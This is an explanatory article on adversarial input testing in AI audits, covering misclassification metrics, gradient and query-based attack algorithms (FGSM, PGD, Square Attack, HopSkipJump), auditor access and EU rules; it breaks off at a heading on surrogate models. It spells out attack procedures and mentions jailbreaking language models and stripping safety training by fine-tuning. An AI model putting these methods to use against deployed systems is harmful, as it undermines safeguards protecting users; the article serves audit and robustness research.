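# Adversarial input testing in AI audits: crafting inputs that cause misclassification, and how often the failures found are real

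## Adversarial inputs and audits: the background

Adversarial input testing means constructing inputs intended to make a machine-learning classifier answer wrongly. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs of road signs into stop signs and speed limits. Auditors use the method alongside ordinary accuracy measurements because some errors almost never appear in a random sample but are easy to produce on purpose. Most of the techniques come from computer security, where researchers tried them on spam filters in the early 2000s and on neural networks that recognise images from 2013 onward.

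### What a classifier computes

A classifier usually computes a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score. With only two categories, a single score and a threshold are enough. In the early spam filters that Lowd and Meek describe in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, every word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds the threshold.

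The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading scores tie or, for the spam filter, the sum equals the threshold. Lowd and Meek located it by turning a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter's output switched. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

The loss measures how wrong the scores are, given the correct label. The usual method converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct category. Suppose a sign classifier gives a stop sign a score of 2.0 for "stop" and 1.0 for "speed limit". The probability of "stop" is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If someone alters the picture so that the scores become 1.2 and 1.6, the probability of "stop" falls to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91, and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

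Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, to lower the loss. A tester can use the same method to raise the loss by holding the weights fixed and changing the input. The tester chooses these changes using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list with one number per pixel. Each number gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed or altered so that a model misclassifies it, while its correct label stays clear to a person. If a tester paints over a stop sign until nobody can read it, the classifier's error doesn't reveal a flaw in the model.

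### Two rates with different denominators

Two numbers summarise most adversarial tests, and readers often confuse them. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give the standard definitions. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the search turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Here are both, for two invented models and 100 invented inputs:

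| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Turned into errors by the attack | 27 | 6 |
| Attack success rate | 27/90 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Still correct after the attack | 63 | 54 |
| Robust accuracy | 63/100 = 63% | 54/100 = 54% |

Model B looks three times as robust when judged by attack success rate, but its robust accuracy is worse because it classified fewer inputs correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, so any two of these figures can be used to calculate the third. Readers can't tell how often a model is right from an audit report that gives only an attack success rate.

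### From spam filters to image networks

Spammers had a practical interest in misclassification well before researchers named it. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that data-mining methods assume the data will not change, whereas spammers and fraudsters rewrite theirs to evade the classifier. Lowd and Meek then measured how much rewriting this takes by training two kinds of filter on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users and padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. To get half of the blocked spam through, a spammer who could only guess at such words needed 150 or fewer, while one who could send test messages and see the results needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them.

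Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that later authors forgot this work and dated the field from the discovery that deep networks have the same weakness. But that discovery did change the scale of the problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They altered photographs of different things too slightly for a viewer to notice, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. Their alterations reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read left it at 51%.

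Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a tiny directed change can do more than a large random one. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, each of which can move by at most a small amount ε. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 (the figures for n and m are invented), the score shifts by 10.5. If each direction is chosen at random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03.

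Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their method takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and L the loss. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the output of the network GoogLeNet on a photograph. On handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple classifier and 89.4% for a stronger neural network. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On small colour photographs of objects, an ε of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. These error rates are measured over all the altered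 test images, so an error rate of 89.4% means a robust accuracy of 10.6%.

Including such images in the training data cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% against the same one-step method. But the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, still lists defence against adversarial examples as a problem that needs research.

### What separates this from measuring accuracy

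To measure accuracy, a tester draws a random sample of inputs like those the system receives in use, counts the errors and infers a rate. If 20 of 1,000 such inputs fail, around 2% is a fair estimate of the error rate on similar traffic. An adversarial tester searches for errors instead of sampling at random. Twenty failures found in a week of searching prove that failures exist and show what they look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter one, because the count also depends on the tester's skill and patience.

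The two kinds of test can also rank systems differently. Lowd and Meek set both of their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. The more accurate filter let through 31% less spam, but its single most favourable feature moved the typical blocked message 63% of the way back to the threshold, against 13% for the weaker filter. The ranking under attack also depends on what the attacker can find out. An attacker who knew the best features would have found the more accurate filter easier to fool, but spammers without feedback would have had slightly more trouble with it, presumably because guesswork seldom turns up the heaviest features.

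The average result of an adversarial test can hide a model's weak spots. Jung and Szyller attacked an image classifier trained on adversarial examples and got a success rate of 36.82% on ordinary test images. They had also given wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones close to the decision boundary. Where the model had learned the wrong label, they searched for a small change that would restore the right one, and succeeded 91.10% of the time. They take the gap as a sign that standard evaluation misses the worst cases. That seems right, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the method's advantage, because a mislabeled image near the boundary ought to be easy to push back. The method also requires an auditor who can retrain the model, so it tests a training method more than a finished product.

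### Who audits, and against what

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote a software-engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent check that a product and its development process conform to stated rules or specifications. By that definition, collecting misclassified images is not enough for an audit, because someone must also have specified beforehand what the system must do.

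A developer's own staff can conduct an audit. They can see the training data and the model's internals, and they can test before launch, when a bad result may still stop the product. But they work for the same company as the people they examine, a conflict of interest that Raji and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can instead hire a contractor, but the contractor also has a conflict because the developer pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the leading AI companies, therefore calls for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Regulators can run their own tests or rely on other people's. Under that proposal, they read the auditors' reports, in some cases receiving the full report while the public gets a summary.

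Outside researchers can audit an AI system without anyone's permission. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes audits that require the developer's cooperation from a narrower kind in which the auditor studies only how the system behaves. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis systems was of the narrower kind, and it found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Independent auditors usually have less access, and may see only the system's outputs.

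Calling a report an "audit" guarantees little by itself. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. More than 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that the field's audits look more like evaluations, which are expected to provide less assurance.

### Where adversarial testing fits in an internal audit

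Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Among other examples, they describe a fictional client that wants a photo booth to take the picture when the customer smiles.

In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it must respect. In mapping, they identify the people responsible and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique that lists the ways a design could fail and ranks them by risk. For the booth, the list includes failures affecting autistic customers and people from cultures where it is not customary to smile for photographs. In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents on the model and its data. They find that 77.8% of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or younger, so older customers may also be at risk.

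Adversarial testing comes in the fourth stage, so the auditors already know which failures they are looking for. They feed the detector inputs tailored to the risks on the list and look for undesirable outputs. Raji and colleagues call this "direct non-statistical testing" and distinguish it from making imperceptible changes to pixels, though they regard the two as complementary. In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations set during scoping. The company might then retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until the customer turns it on, or drop the product.

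The auditors rank risks by combining each failure's severity with its likelihood, which they estimate partly from how often the failure occurred during adversarial testing. That estimate is suspect because they chose the test inputs to cause failures. A detector that misses 40 of 50 faces chosen this way may miss very few of the booth's actual customers or a great many, depending on who they are. Both of the paper's clients are invented, so it offers a design for an audit but no evidence of how many real failures such an audit would catch.

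### Where the inputs come from, and what a result is worth

Auditors get their test inputs from three sources. An algorithm can search for them, as the one-step gradient method does when it shifts every pixel of a photograph. A simulator can also produce them. For example, someone testing a car's pedestrian detector can render the same street crossing at dusk, then in rain, then with the pedestrian half hidden by a van, until the detector misses her. Finally, a person who knows the task can create them. An auditor who suspects that a smile detector will fail on closed-mouth smiles can photograph some.

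Whatever the source of the inputs, the value of the test depends on whether the failures it finds are real and what can be concluded if it finds none. The shifted pixels may no longer fool the system once they pass through a camera, and the detector that missed a rendered pedestrian might have detected a real one. People may reasonably disagree about the label for the photographed smile. If the search finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the tester may have searched in the wrong way. A tester who tried only faint random noise on the digit classifiers of 2013 would have found few failures, yet a directed change too small to hinder a human reader reduced their accuracy to zero.

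## Setting the claim, the allowed changes and the auditor's access

Before starting a search, an auditor and the client have to agree on what would count as a result. Suppose a carmaker hires an auditor to test a classifier that reads traffic signs, and they write this specification:

> The auditor will attack the sign classifier with adversarial examples. The classifier passes if it is at least 90% robust to small changes that leave the sign recognisable.

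Two competent auditors could follow the same instruction and reach opposite verdicts. One might shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, while the other puts stickers on stop signs. They might also have different access to the model, such as its weights or only a login. The 90% is ambiguous too, because it could be a share of all the signs or only of those the classifier read correctly before the attack.

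### The claim under test

Some claims fall to a single counterexample and others don't. A developer may guarantee the answer for one particular image:

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, x the image, y its correct label, δ the change and ‖δ‖ the size of the change. As Jung and Szyller point out, a single change within the budget ε that alters the classifier's answer disproves this guarantee. The guarantees for other images may still hold, unless the counterexample reveals a mistake in the method of proof.

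A claim of 90% robust accuracy allows 100 errors on 1,000 test images, so to refute it the auditor must find at least 101 on the same images and within the same budget. If the claim covers all the signs the classifier will be used on, and the 1,000 images are a random sample of them, 101 errors aren't enough, because chance alone often moves the count by about 10. A count of 130 would be hard to explain by chance. The auditor must also draw the images before searching for errors, because someone who picks images that look easy to attack can find 130 errors even when the claim is true.

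The 100 permitted errors could all be on stop signs. Jung and Szyller therefore want an audit to measure severity, meaning how small a change is enough to cause an error, separately from coverage, meaning how many inputs fail. A single score would hide the difference between an audit that finds a few failures from tiny changes and one that finds many from larger changes. A carmaker that cares most about stop signs can add a requirement that a single confirmed failure would violate, for example that no sticker may make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit.

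### Which changes the test allows

For images, researchers usually limit the change with a norm, a formula that reduces all the pixel changes to one number. The most common norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a limit of 4/255, the tester can change every value in the picture by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps. Other norms take the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or count how many values changed.

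A budget of 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 4 steps out of 255, excludes every visible sticker. A black sticker on a white part of the sign changes a few values by as much as 255 steps, about 64 times the limit, and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier could therefore have perfect robust accuracy at 4/255 and still fail whenever someone puts a sticker on a sign. A test of printed patches needs a budget that limits their number, area and position but allows any colour.

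The smallest change to a text is a whole character or word. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" hardly affects the meaning of an advertisement, while deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A limit on the number of changed words therefore can't ensure that the correct label stays the same, so a person has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

Programs and web pages also have to keep working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why a search over numbers is not enough to ensure this. A malware classifier converts an app into a list of numbers, such as a 1 for each permission the app requests and a 0 for each it doesn't. A tester can easily compute which numbers to change, but then has to build an app that produces the new list, and there is usually no formula for doing so.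 Removing the code that sends text messages might fool the classifier, but it would break a malicious app that makes money from premium-rate texts. Copying in code from a harmless app might add a feature the tester wants along with unwanted ones, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

They list four constraints that a test of real objects should state in advance. The examples in this table are illustrations:

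| Constraint | Sticker on a road sign | Reworded message | Malicious Android app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add one printed sticker | Replace words | Add code but remove none |
| Preserved semantics | It is still a stop sign | It makes the same request | It still does its harm |
| Plausibility | It resembles ordinary graffiti | A person could have written it | An analyst sees a normal app |
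| Robustness to preprocessing | The effect survives image compression | The effect survives spelling correction | The effect survives removal of unused code |

The same constraints apply to a phishing page, which must still load, look like the bank's site and collect the password after the tester alters its code.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat an altered program as equivalent to the original if both pass a chosen set of automated tests. If the tests cover too little of the program's behaviour, the auditor may count a broken program as a successful attack. Plausibility is even harder to automate, and earlier researchers often asked experts in the field to judge it.

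Some published attacks on malware classifiers look weaker when judged by these constraints. One group only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions, and a simple check for unused permissions would have exposed the added entries. Another group may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why so many of its altered apps failed to run properly. But Pierazzi and colleagues met the constraints and still evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version hardened against attack. They transplanted code between real apps, using a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and took a few minutes on average to alter each one.

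### What counts as a failure

A test can count any wrong answer as a failure (an untargeted attack) or only a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Reading a 50 km/h sign as 60 km/h is an error, but a carmaker will worry more about a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and a targeted attack searches for that specific error.

The specification can also require a margin. Pierazzi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target category's score exceeds the highest other score by more than κ, the confidence they require. If a stop sign scores 1.2 for "stop" and 1.6 for the target, "speed limit", after an attack, the margin is 0.4, so the attack succeeds if κ is 0 and fails if κ is 0.5. Requiring a wide margin excludes errors that a slight change in the light might undo, but also some errors that would occur on the road.

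The parties must also decide whether to count failures of the model alone or only failures of the whole product. A car may combine several video frames or use map data before it acts on a sign, so a classifier error may not change how the car drives. If the auditor tests only the finished product, a pass does not show whether the classifier was sound or another component corrected its errors.

### What the auditor may see

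A threat model defines what the tester or attacker may change, know and query. In Jung and Szyller's threat model, which is typical of research on image classifiers, the attacker knows the architecture, weights, defence and gradients, and may change the input within the budget but can't alter the training data.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five forms of access:

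| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search by trial and error, try attacks built on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Steer the search by small shifts in those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model without copying it | Use gradients, alter internal signals, retrain the model on new examples |
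| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Aim tests at likely weak points and trace failures to their causes |

Outside-the-box access supplements the other four. If the sign classifier's training data contains hardly any snow-covered signs, an auditor who knows this can start by testing the classifier on them.

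Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, even when the public will only ever have black-box access to the product. An auditor who can only try inputs has too many to choose from and must rely on hunches. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which change to try next. Many black-box attacks get the same information indirectly. The crudest way to estimate a gradient is to change each pixel value slightly, one at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries for an ordinary photograph. An auditor with the weights can get the gradient in one calculation. Other black-box attackers compute the gradient on a surrogate model they control and hope that the resulting input also fools the target.

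They also cite evidence that white-box searches find different kinds of failure. Gradient-based searches against language models produce gibberish that no person would think of typing. Auditors can also disturb the signals inside a network, and several studies of image classifiers found that models which withstand this tend to withstand altered images too. Other researchers removed most of the safety training from language models by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor limited to queries can't test for this weakness. A developer who knows the queries in advance can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

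This evidence is strongest for image classifiers. Casper and colleagues collect other people's experiments and do not run black-box and white-box audits on the same product to count what each finds. They concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. They also cite some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, which came from gradient searches on an openly available model. This example supports both sides, because the attackers needed gradients but not from the models they attacked.

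A search that finds no failures is better evidence of robustness if the auditor had white-box access and could use the model's gradients. A failure found with white-box access is harder to interpret. If the threat model limits the attacker to queries, the auditor still has to show that such an attacker could find the same input. Otherwise, the weakness may matter only if the weights leak.

### Why developers limit access

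In all publicly known external audits of leading AI systems as of January 2024, auditors had only black-box access and, at most, a little documentation. Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or leak a model that others could misuse. An audit could also reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to lawsuits. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

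They propose three kinds of remedy for leaks:

- **Technical.** The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets auditors run their procedures through an interface. Auditors can first develop their tests on a mock model. The interface needs careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let someone reconstruct the weights.
- **Physical.** Auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in this way. On-site work is flexible but expensive.
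- **Legal.** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a developer already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. That seems a fair answer to the worry about leaks, but it doesn't reassure a developer that mainly fears what the auditor will find. Casper and colleagues expect such developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires otherwise.

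### What the law and official guidance require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, including those that arise from the system's surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". A sign made misleading by mud would seem to fall under paragraph 4, and a sign with a sticker meant to fool the classifier under paragraph 5, though the classifier may fail on both for the same reason. The article requires developers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not robustness levels.

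The obligations in Article 15 do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Motor vehicles fall under separate legislation, so Article 15 will not apply directly to the carmaker's sign classifier.

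*Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. Developers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

Neither article specifies a perturbation budget, a form of access, a minimum search effort or a pass mark. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in both articles that they hope technical standards will address. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025 and have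 published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and refers developers to a code of practice.

Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office may order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises directly, and may appoint independent experts and auditors to help. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk product, the original developer must usually provide technical access for testing. Neither rule gives outside researchers a right to the model's weights.

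*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary US guide to attacks on machine learning, published by NIST. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies (2026) describes it as a taxonomy that covers the stage at which an attack occurs and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. An auditor can use the taxonomy's headings to write a threat model, but has to supply the numbers.

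### The specification, rewritten

Here is a better version of the carmaker's specification, with invented figures:

> The claim is that version 3.2 of the sign classifier keeps at least 90% robust accuracy against stickers. The auditor first draws 1,000 daytime photographs, each of a different sign, at random from the carmaker's road footage. The auditor may then add an image of one flat sticker to each photograph. The sticker may have any printable pattern, but it may cover at most 5% of the sign's face and none of its lettering or symbol. The auditor has the classifier's weights and gradients and may take up to 10,000 search steps per photograph. A sticker causes a failure if it meets two conditions. The classifier must name a different sign, with a score high enough for the car to act on, in at least eight of ten renderings that vary the distance, angle and light. At least two of three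 people who haven't seen the original photograph must still name the sign correctly. Errors on the unaltered photographs also count against the 90%. The auditor reports those errors, the attack success rate and the smallest sticker that caused a failure on each photograph. There is also a separate requirement that no permitted sticker make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. The auditor prints and photographs any sticker that appears to do so before reporting it.

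Both sides can now work out what the classifier needs to pass. If it misreads 40 of the 1,000 photographs before the attack, stickers may cause at most 60 more errors among the 960 it read correctly, which is an attack success rate of 6.25%. If the auditor finds 70 more errors, the classifier misses the target on these photographs.

The carmaker and the auditor could still argue about the numbers. A vandal could exceed the 5% limit, and a larger sticker might fool the classifier far more often. The auditor might also want more than 10,000 steps for photographs where the search was still making progress. Because the sample contains only daytime photographs, the carmaker can't use a pass to support any claim about signs at night.

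## Searching by algorithm, with gradients or with queries

Once a specification fixes the allowed changes, finding an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it like this:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, x is the original image, y is its correct label and δ is the change. If each of a photograph's 150,000 pixel values can move by up to 4 brightness steps in either direction, each value has 9 options and there are 9^150,000 possible changes, too many to try. A tester with the model's weights can use the gradient to calculate a promising direction for the change. Testers without them have to use the scores or labels the classifier returns, or a different model.

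### One gradient step

The simplest case is a linear classifier with a single score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the inputs, the w's their weights and b a constant. Suppose the tester wants to push the score up across the threshold. Changing each input xᵢ by δᵢ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. No term in this sum can exceed ε × |wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The tester can choose every δᵢ independently, so the largest possible rise is

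ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, the directed change adds 0.001 per input and raises the score by 1.0. That is enough to cross the threshold if the original score is 0.8 below it. If the score is 1.2 below, no change within ε can cross the threshold, and the tester has proved this with one calculation.

The fast gradient sign method uses the signs of the loss gradient instead of the signs of the weights. For a linear classifier, these signs all match, or are all opposite if the tester needs to lower the score, so the method finds the worst change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. An ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

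In a deep network the gradient changes with the input, so the gradient at the original image is reliable only close to that image, and a single large step can overshoot. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a budget of 16/255. One full-sized step fooled it on 49.2% of photographs, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. A tester who used only the one-step method would have greatly overestimated the network's resistance to attack.

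### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to take many small steps without exceeding the budget. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
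4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the worst result for the classifier.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The pixel must stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient at this pixel negative, the pixel drops to 106. The one-step method would have moved it to 92 or 108 and stopped.

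Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and three restarts on small pictures of clothing. An image counted as robust only if all three runs failed. With these settings a pixel can travel five times the budget, enough to cross its whole allowed range twice. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step. But the loss curves were a poor guide to robustness, because they looked much alike for two adversarially trained models with quite different robust accuracies.

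Restarting the search from different points reduces the chance that a poor starting point hides a failure. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, and none had a much higher loss than the rest. The researchers conjecture that no other gradient-based method will do much better. They concede that an isolated image with a much higher loss could exist that none of their runs found.

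That conjecture assumes that the search works properly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two common settings that can make it fail, the fixed step size and the usual loss. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct category. With scores of 2.0 for "stop" and 1.0 for "speed limit", that factor is 0.27. If a developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answers, but the factor falls to about 10⁻⁴⁴ and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The search then stays where it started, and the tester records the classifier as robust.

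The remedy is a loss based on the scores, such as the highest wrong score minus the correct one, because its gradient does not vanish when the classifier is confident. Croce and Hein also divide this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the loss. Their search, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.

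Croce and Hein compared the variants on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist small changes. The best of the usual fixed-step versions left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.42% with the simple score difference. Auto-PGD with the rescaled loss left 48.53%. A tester using the usual loss and a fixed step would therefore have overstated robust accuracy by about six percentage points on average, mostly because of the loss. Croce and Hein included two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack, a standard battery of searches.

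The same procedure works for the carmaker's stickers with a different projection. After each step, the tester restores every pixel outside the sticker to its original value and limits the pixels inside it to printable colours. Gradients help less in deciding where to put the sticker, so the tester can use the restarts to try other positions. The specification's 10,000 steps per photograph would allow 50 positions with 200 steps each.

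### Searching for the smallest change

A tester can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The requirement that the label change is hard for a gradient method to use, because the label either changes or doesn't, with no measure of how close it is to changing. A common solution is to minimise the size of the change to the input plus a constant c times a penalty for being classified correctly. The tester tries several values of c, because too small a value produces a tiny change that doesn't alter the label, and too large a value produces a bigger change than necessary.

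*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that a well-known search of this kind, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, had to change photographs by an average distance of only 0.96 to get them classified in a chosen wrong category. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. Spread over 150,000 values, it comes to about 0.6 of a brightness step per value.

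A cruder method is to run projected gradient descent at 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and so on, and record the first budget at which it succeeds. Suppose five signs first fail at 1/255, 2/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 9/255. Then three of the five fail at a budget of 4/255, and four fail at 8/255. The auditor can report robust accuracy at every budget tried instead of only one, which helps when the parties can't agree on a budget or the client wants to know how severe the failures are.

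The recorded distance is an upper limit on the smallest distance that causes a misclassification. If a search first finds a misclassification at 6/255, a better search might have found one at 3/255. Average distances from different audits are therefore comparable only if the auditors searched equally hard.

### Square Attack, which uses scores

A tester without the model's weights can still change the input and watch the scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does this without estimating a gradient. It tries to reduce the correct category's lead in score over the highest-scoring other category.

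1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full budget ε, at random. Send the image to the classifier and note the lead.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, set the change in each colour to +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Send the new image. If the lead has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the lead falls below zero or the queries run out.

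On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the first squares have sides of 50 pixels. The sides shrink to about 35 pixels after 10 rounds and 25 after 50, and end at 3.

The shape matters because the first layer of many image networks combines the pixels in small square patches. A square change completely covers more of these patches than the same number of pixels in any other arrangement. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels took an average of 339 queries, compared with 73 for changing the same number in a square. On VGG-16, another standard network, the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the photographs, since the median number of queries was 1.

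Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed Square Attack 10,000 queries per photograph and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack failed on 0.3% of photographs for one network and on none for the other two. Under a different budget, which limits the total squared change, it was less efficient and failed on up to 7.1%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works on some defended models whose gradients mislead other searches.

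### HopSkipJump, which uses only the label

Some systems return a label and nothing else. Most small changes then produce no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. HopSkipJump, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore starts on the wrong side of the boundary and works back towards the original:

1. Mix random noise into the original image until the classifier gets it wrong.
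2. Try the image halfway between this one and the original. If the classifier gets it wrong, go halfway again towards the original, and if not, go back halfway. A few repetitions locate the boundary.
3. Make about 100 tiny random changes to the image at the boundary and query each result. Add together the changes that gave a wrong label and subtract the ones that gave the right label. The sum points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong answers.
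4. Take a step in that direction, halving its length until the result is misclassified. Then go back to step 2.

Each round usually ends with a misclassified image closer to the original. The third step uses most of the queries. Its sample grows with the square root of the round number, so the first ten rounds need about 2,250 queries for these tiny changes alone.

With HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, the median change needed to cause a misclassification was 0.057 (about 15/255) after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000, and 0.007 (less than two brightness steps) after 20,000. Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, needed 0.030 after 20,000 queries. Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder. HopSkipJump's median for that task was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, partly because the search has to begin from an unrelated photograph of the target category.

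Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the large query budgets of such methods to estimating a direction at the boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a method that gets some of that information from a surrogate model's gradients, which it combines with HopSkipJump's estimate.

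### Transfer from a surrogate model

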